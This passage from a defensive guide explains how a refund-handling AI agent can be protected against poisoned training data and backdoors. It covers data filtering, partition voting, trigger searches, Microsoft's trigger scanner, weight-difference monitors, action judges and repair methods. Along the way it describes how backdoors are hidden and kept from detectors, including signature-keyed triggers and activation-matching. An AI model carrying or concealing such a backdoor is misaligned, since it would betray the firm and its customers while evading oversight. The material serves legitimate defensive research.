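Rewriting worked better than the other general methods. On this model, it cut the average over the four subjects from 60% to 33%, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. It didn't help with the United Kingdom, and each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of 10 points could be chance. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but it was trained on real examples of all four poisons, which no buyer would have.

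The rows for activation clustering and spectral signatures are a weaker test of those methods than they appear. Both methods use representations from a model trained on the poisoned data, but Draganov and colleagues took theirs from a general-purpose sentence model that had never seen it. It's still doubtful that the original versions would have worked, because every example was poisoned and there was no clean majority to compare against.

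Filtering is still useful, because most of the filters did stop more conventional poison. It forces an attacker to avoid strange words and openly harmful answers. Draganov and colleagues say their poisoned examples looked harmless to them, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

### Limiting what rare examples can teach

A buyer can also leave the data unchanged and train in a way that gives rare examples less influence. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) found that a language model fine-tuned on poisoned data learns the main task first and the trigger later. They tried to get the model to learn the task but not the trigger by making fewer passes through the data, taking smaller steps or training through a narrow bottleneck that limits how much the weights can change.

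On a set of film reviews with a meaningless word as the trigger, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 dimensions to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%. Fewer passes and smaller steps also worked in most tests. They didn't help much on a set of news articles in which the trigger was a type of sentence structure, perhaps because rewriting the articles to fit that structure changed them so much that the trigger was easy to learn.

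The model in these experiments was RoBERTa, which is tiny by current standards, and newer models may learn a trigger too quickly for the buyer to stop training in time. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned its backdoor in a single pass over the data. With synthetic data, a tight limit on the weights can also increase the risk, since it made subliminal learning stronger.

Other methods remove suspicious examples during training. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied slightly altered images that make a model misclassify one chosen picture. When they trained from random weights, only 8% of 500 poisoned images made the attack succeed. The gradients of those images became isolated from the rest early in training, so their method drops examples with isolated gradients. When they trained only the last layer of a pre-trained model, about 90% of the poisoned images were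 effective.

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite, looking for images whose representations are unusually close together, because a shared trigger makes poisoned images resemble one another. It also needs ten trusted images per class to tell poisoned clusters from harmless ones. Both approaches make sense for the attacks they were designed for, but a buyer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell whether to distrust isolated examples or tightly clustered ones.

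### Training many models and taking a vote

A defense can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, but this has drawbacks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every input. A fixed calculation on each example's content decides which part it joins, so an attacker who adds examples can't change which parts the honest ones join.

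Each added example affects one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose there are 250 models, of which 160 vote for "stop sign", 60 for "speed limit" and the rest for other signs. A poisoned example can at worst turn one "stop sign" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which shortens the lead by two. After 49 of these changes the count is 111 to 109, and "stop sign" still wins. After 50 it is a tie. In general, the number of added or removed examples that can't change the answer is

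(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two parts, so the same lead protects against only 24 alterations.

The guarantee also applies if the buyer's dataset is already poisoned. If the models trained on it produce this lead, removing any 49 examples would not change the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

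The price is that each model sees very little data.

| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned additions tolerated on at least half of test images | Total training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
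| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

Models can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, so the vote stays accurate. On CIFAR-10, where Tran and colleagues' single models reached 92–93% accuracy, the vote reaches 70% and tolerates nine poisoned images. Adding more models makes both figures worse, because the models become so inaccurate that their votes spread across the classes. The buyer also has to run every model on every input once the system is in use.

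Training separate models on different parts of a dataset reduces accuracy much less if outsiders can change only the labels, as when a firm sends its own photographs to a labelling company. Each model can then learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got 89.0% accuracy, and at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly with 392 training labels changed.

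There may be no general method much better than partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient way of learning needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate many more than N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. For a decision that takes 500 examples to learn, N/n in the refund firm's dataset is 50, which is about the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

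Voting doesn't suit a model that writes text, because two good answers can differ in nearly every word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) instead calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the models produce a particular harmful word or phrase. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this method faster but weakens its guarantees. The guarantees were stronger for supervised fine-tuning than for direct preference optimisation. They have to cover an attacker who can change the examples in any way, not just one who ranks answers.

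The refund firm could use a vote for the single decision to approve or refuse a refund. It could also put all of one writer's dialogues in the same part, so that a dishonest writer would control only one vote however many poisoned examples they wrote. Levine and Feizi didn't test this variation, and it depends on the vendor honestly labelling who wrote each dialogue.

### Which checks to run

A filter's value depends on how much more poison an attacker must supply to get past it. If 50 examples have to survive and the filter catches a share c, the attacker needs

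50 / (1 − c)

A filter that catches 8% of poisoned examples would raise the number an attacker must submit to 54, which hardly matters. A filter as good as AprielGuard was on web traces would raise it to 163. One that caught 87.5% would raise it to 400, which is everything one of the vendor's writers produces, so a writer working alone would be unlikely to succeed.

The extra poisoned examples also make it more likely that a reader will come across one. If the firm reads 500 of the vendor's 20,000 dialogues, the sample has a 71% chance of including at least one poisoned example when there are 50 in the dataset, and a 98% chance when there are 163. Reading and filtering are therefore more useful together than the results for either alone would suggest.

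The firm should read a sample of its traces, compare their word counts, and list the addresses and tools that appear in them. These checks take a few days at most and stop careless attacks. A language-model judge is worth adding if its instructions describe the job. It is better to ask the judge whether an action serves the customer's request than whether the text is harmful. The firm shouldn't filter its customer-service traces with an off-the-shelf guardrail without first measuring the guardrail's false-positive rate on traces the firm trusts.

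The firm can also measure the catch rate by planting a few dozen harmless test examples, each with an odd word or a wrong action, and counting how many the reviewers and the judge find. The firm has to remove these examples before training. The measured rate applies only to the kinds of poison the firm thought to imitate.

Outlier methods are a reasonable extra for someone who trains a classifier on labelled data and has the budget to train it twice. There is little evidence for using them on free text. Partition voting makes sense for a narrow decision that a model can learn from few examples, or when outsiders supply only the labels. For the synthetic part of the data, the firm would do better to spend the money on the control-set comparison.

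## Testing the trained model and repairing it

Poisoned examples that get past the filters change the model's weights, and nobody can see the effect by reading them. The refund firm has two good opportunities to check for it. Before it adopts a base model, it has the publisher's weights but none of the data used to train them. After fine-tuning, it also has its own training data and can compare the finished agent with the base model.

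The second test, run after fine-tuning, is needed even if the base model tests clean. Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly worked until fine-tuning taught the model its conversation format, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger.

### Guessing the trigger

A tester who knows what bad behaviour to look for can insert candidate words into ordinary test requests and see which words produce it. To test how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights for *ToxScreen*. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into about 150 requests each, and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that construct a trigger from the model's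 gradients never found the real one, and instead produced strings that broke the model's safety training in general.

The real trigger was always on the list, and the researchers inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. A buyer has neither advantage. The search also takes a lot of computation, since testing one model requires it to write about 3.6 million answers. Searching for two-token phrases made from the same list would raise the number of candidates from 24,000 to 576 million.

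False leads are common too. In one model, a typical random token made it comply with 53% of harmful requests, and in another the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious in itself, so a buyer can reject it without knowing the cause.

A trigger based on a subject may be easier to find, because similar subjects can also activate the backdoor. One model that Hughes and colleagues had poisoned to respond to a particular politician also responded to other politicians, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tries a few dozen broad subjects might therefore activate the backdoor without finding the exact trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal calculations to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger of this kind. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

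### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a way to shorten the list of candidates by getting the model to reveal them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well and will often write them out. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it doesn't train or alter the model. It works in four steps:

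1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this 510 times with different settings for how it chooses words.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the fragments of text that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary requests and score how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. Try the ten best fragments on more requests and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

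The score in the third step combines three measurements:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × (log-probability of the usual answer)

A low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the request. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the request. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is. It is about 6.9 when 1,000 words are equally likely and 0 when one word is certain, so a trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes it towards 0. The last term falls when the fragment makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

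Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and in six it produced code with security flaws.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
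| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (88%) and five of six insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as 20%. On the fixed-sentence models, it found more backdoors than two other recent detectors, one of which was given the exact sentence to look for.

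The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

A buyer who thinks there is a 1-in-50 chance of a backdoor could lower that to about 1 in 400 after a clean scan, but only for backdoors like those the scan was tested on. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half the training examples, about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed sentence. A model may memorise 50 poisoned examples among 25,000 much less well. They also chose the weights a, b and c and the final test separately for each type of backdoor. For the refund agent, someone would have to write a final test that counts improper refunds.

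Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, can't examine a model available only through an online service, and should be one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it mainly addresses fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. That text stood out when the researchers compared the suspect model with a second model, which a buyer may not have.

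### Questioning the model

Draganov and colleagues audited models poisoned by Phantom Transfer in three ways. First, they used an automated auditor, in which one language model questions the poisoned model over several turns and another judges the conversation. Second, they asked the poisoned model directly about its preferences. Third, for models with public weights, they wrote the first few words of an answer, such as the start of a sentence about the model's loyalties, and let the model finish it. A language model then judged whether the direct answers and completed sentences seemed suspicious.

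The automated auditor gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Direct questions did better. The judge flagged 100% of the tests on models that had a plain preference for Reagan, but it also flagged 30% of the tests on the clean model. Such a flag would justify raising a buyer's suspicion from 1 in 50 to only about 1 in 16. Fixed opening words gave mixed results.

Direct questions and fixed opening words did much worse on models that favoured Catholicism only when a question mentioned Reagan. A question about favourite religions doesn't contain the trigger, so the model mostly answers it as a clean model would. Asking more questions helps only if some touch on the right subject, and few did in the public question sets that Liang and colleagues checked.

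*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger. The buyer can then test that trigger on the model. If the model doesn't state a trigger that works, the buyer still can't tell whether the model is clean.

### Comparing the weights with an earlier version

The changes in the weights during fine-tuning may also reveal a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, begin by subtracting the starting weights from the finished ones:

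ΔW = W<sub>finished</sub> − W<sub>base</sub>

They break this difference into separate directions and keep the 20 that contribute most from each of two tables of weights in every layer. A model with 32 layers then has 1,280 directions to monitor. If fine-tuning taught the model a backdoor, one of these directions may correspond to it, and ordinary inputs will hardly affect that direction.

While the model is in use, the monitor measures how closely the model's activations line up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. If ordinary inputs have always scored between −0.12 and 0.15 on one direction, the monitor flags an input that scores 0.6 and then widens the normal range to include it. The buyer should examine the alarm before allowing that change, because otherwise the next input with the same trigger could pass unflagged.

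Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. The monitor caught 93–100% of triggered inputs and flagged under 1% of harmless ones. They also proved a limit on false alarms. If all the inputs come from the same kind of traffic, the nth input has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far in a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

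2t / n

For 1,280 directions, the upper bound on the rate is 26% after 10,000 inputs, and lowering it to 1% takes 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, as it was in the tests, because one unusual input may be extreme in many directions at once.

Boisvert and colleagues tried the method on their backdoored agents. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. In the customer-service test, they had set the normal range using 1,000 examples, mostly of general tool use, so real airline conversations looked abnormal. In the web test, even 10,000 traces from the same environment didn't prevent false alarms.

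If one of the refund agent's 10,000 tasks is malicious, a monitor with a 97% false-positive rate would raise about 9,700 false alarms along with the true one. Checking them at two minutes each would take 323 hours. A 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms, which would take just over three hours to check. The monitor was useless on the web tasks because it flagged everything.

The firm could get better results by setting the range with its own customer conversations. But comparing its finished agent with the downloaded base model reveals only what its own fine-tuning added. A backdoor from the publisher is in both sets of weights, so it largely cancels out. To look for such a backdoor, the firm would need to compare against the model the publisher started from. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried examining the finished weights alone, which worked perfectly on some models and hardly better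 than chance on others.

An attacker may try to leave fewer traces. Hughes and colleagues trained models to follow a trigger while keeping their activations on ordinary inputs close to those of the original model. A backdoor that made answers negative still had an average attack success rate of about 68%, excluding runs that ruined the largest model. A backdoor that switched off refusals averaged only 9%, compared with 39% in ordinary training. Hiding a backdoor this way can therefore weaken it, depending on what the backdoor is meant to do.

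### Watching the agent's actions

A run-time judge can block a harmful action without identifying what caused it. Boisvert and colleagues had three versions of GPT-5 judge the actions of their backdoored agents.

| Judge | Web: attacks caught | Web: harmless actions flagged | Customer service: attacks caught | Customer service: harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
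| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

GPT-5 mini made no errors in the web setting, but in customer service it missed every attack and flagged most of the legitimate work. The largest model caught fewer web attacks than either smaller one. Some of the customer-service percentages are consistent with very small counts (87.5% is seven out of eight), so the exact ranking may not mean much.

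Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context, because the same action can be legitimate in one task and harmful in another. The refund firm should therefore give its judge the order record and the whole conversation. It should also test the judge on the firm's own tasks before letting it block anything, since success on web pages is evidently a poor guide to success on refunds.

An alternative that requires fewer resources is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one that scored a triggered input above a harmless one more than 99% of the time in a test model, although the researchers hadn't trained it on the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar probes on a different backdoored model. Their probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly separate inputs with the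 trigger from those without it. The 99% figure may therefore depend on the particular backdoor.

### What theory rules out

Better tools won't necessarily solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove two limits on what any tester can do.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows how to hide a backdoor from a tester who can send the model any number of inputs but can't read its weights. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures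 exist, as most internet security does. Someone who could inspect the model might notice the extra check.

The second result applies even when the tester has all the weights and the training data, but only to certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers. A dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure but draws those numbers from a specially prepared distribution. To tell them from honestly drawn numbers, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof doesn't cover large language models.

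These results mean that no clean test result can guarantee a model is free of backdoors if its publisher is willing to use cryptography. Microsoft's scanner may still detect the backdoors it was built for.

A firm can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks in which the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct delivery charge is a straight-line function of a parcel's weight, and the trigger is a weight of exactly 10 kg. When a customer asks about a 10 kg parcel, the firm picks a random number, say 3, asks the model about 7 kg and 13 kg instead, and averages the two answers. On a straight line, the average is the correct charge for 10 kg. The attacker couldn't predict the 3, so neither question is likely to contain the trigger. The method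 doesn't help with most language tasks, because there is no comparable way to combine the answers to two random questions into a reply to a customer.

### What to do when poison is suspected

If the refund agent has approved several improper refunds after customers used the same odd phrase, the firm should first stop the agent from issuing refunds and hand the work to staff. The firm should also save the weights, training data and logs, because the logged conversations may contain the trigger.

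Returning to an earlier version restores a safe service only if that version predates the poisoning. If the poison came from the vendor's latest batch, last quarter's agent may be clean, but if it came from the base model, every version built on that model has the same backdoor. The inventory of suppliers should show which case applies to each suspected source.

The firm can then search its 25,000 examples for the phrase. If the phrase appears in 60 dialogues that all carry the same writer's number, that writer is the main suspect. The firm should remove all 400 of that writer's dialogues, because the others may contain variations that the search missed, and 50 remaining poisoned examples could be enough to plant the backdoor again. Dropping the other 340 removes only another 1.4% of the firm's data.

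A text search won't find a trigger that is a topic or a writing style. If the logged conversations still reproduce the bad behaviour, the firm can train a model without the data from half of the 50 writers and see whether the behaviour disappears. By repeatedly halving the suspects, it can narrow 50 writers to one in six rounds. This assumes that one writer supplied enough poison to matter. Clean data can also help a model learn a trigger, as Clarke and colleagues found, so a backdoor might disappear because the firm removed clean examples that helped the model learn it. The firm can check for this by training another model without the other half's data. If the backdoor disappears both times, the firm can't yet blame either half.

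If no group of examples accounts for the behaviour, the base model may be the source. The firm can fine-tune a model from an unrelated publisher on the same data and rerun the logged conversations. If the behaviour is gone, the original publisher's weights are the likelier source, though the new model might have learned less from poisoned examples in the data.

Once it has found the source, the firm should retrain from sound base weights on the remaining data, not continue training the existing agent.

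### Cheaper ways to repair a model

Retraining removes poison only if the firm knows which data or weights to leave out. Other methods change the existing model and don't require that knowledge, but they are less reliable. The most familiar is fine-tuning on clean data, after which attack success rates in the agent experiments ranged from 2% to 100%.

**Pruning** means setting some weights to zero or removing whole parts of the network. It would work well if backdoors used a small, separate part of the model. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this with backdoors that switched off refusals. Removing half of one kind of component cut the average attack success rate from about 21% to 7–10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test.

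For backdoors that made answers negative, the same amount of pruning lowered the success rate from 46% to about 26% and again reduced the test score by about a quarter. Removing 90% left the models only guessing on the knowledge test, but the success rate rose to 61–81%, so pruning can ruin a model without disabling its backdoor.

More precise removal has a similar problem, because the part of a model that recognises a trigger isn't necessarily the part that needs to be removed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered inputs almost perfectly, but removing them often left the behaviour unchanged. Removing some features in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer did suppress the behaviour.

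**Unlearning** trains a model to stop using certain knowledge or behaving in a certain way. It is easiest if the firm knows the trigger, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) is one attempt to extend it to unknown triggers. Even successful unlearning may hide the behaviour without erasing it. By adjusting a model's activations, Zhong and Raghunathan partly recovered dangerous biological and computer-security knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

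Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations in ways that tend to cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly anyway. The firm doesn't have to guess the trigger, but it must know which behaviour it wants to prevent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, but this is not a general guarantee.

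The firm should retrain the model if it can afford to. The cheaper methods are most useful when the firm can't identify or replace the model's source. After using them, it should assume the repaired model may still have a backdoor.

### Checking a repair without the trigger

No set of tests can show that a repaired model has no backdoor, so the firm's best evidence is the model's history. If the poison was only in one writer's dialogues, a model trained from sound weights without those dialogues can't have learned the backdoor. This conclusion depends on the inventory being complete and accurate.

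The firm can also replay the conversations in which the agent misbehaved. If the repaired agent approves no improper refunds in 300 trials, the true rate for similar conversations is probably below 1%. The test should include variations on the suspected phrase, placed in different parts of the conversation. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of triggers could too.

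The firm should keep some of these variations out of the repair and use them only for testing. In *Sleeper Agents*, training a model against inputs that provoked bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect. A model trained on every known variation could pass a test that uses those variations and still respond to the one the attacker uses.

If the firm has no logged misbehaviour to replay, it can test the repair method by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, such as one that makes the agent add an odd word to its reply. It then applies the repair and measures how often the backdoor still works. A method that fails this test isn't worth trusting. Success is weaker evidence because an attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove. Zhan and colleagues' durable backdoors survived clean fine-tuning much better than ordinary ones.

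### Limiting what the agent can do

Since a backdoor may remain after all these tests, the firm should also restrict what the agent can do. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the restrictions. Telling the model never to refund more than £50 offers little protection, because the backdoor may override the instruction.

As well as the £50 limit on each refund, the firm could limit automatic refunds to £5,000 a day, which would cap the loss at £35,000 if the firm took a week to notice the attack. The software could also send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. An attacker could then still get free goods but couldn't send money to someone else's account.

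Access to information should be limited too. Boisvert and colleagues warn that an agent without access to outside servers could still email confidential data through an approved connection. The refund agent needs to see only one customer's order at a time, so the software should show it only that order and send its emails only to the address on the account. A triggered agent could then leak very little data, and only to that address.
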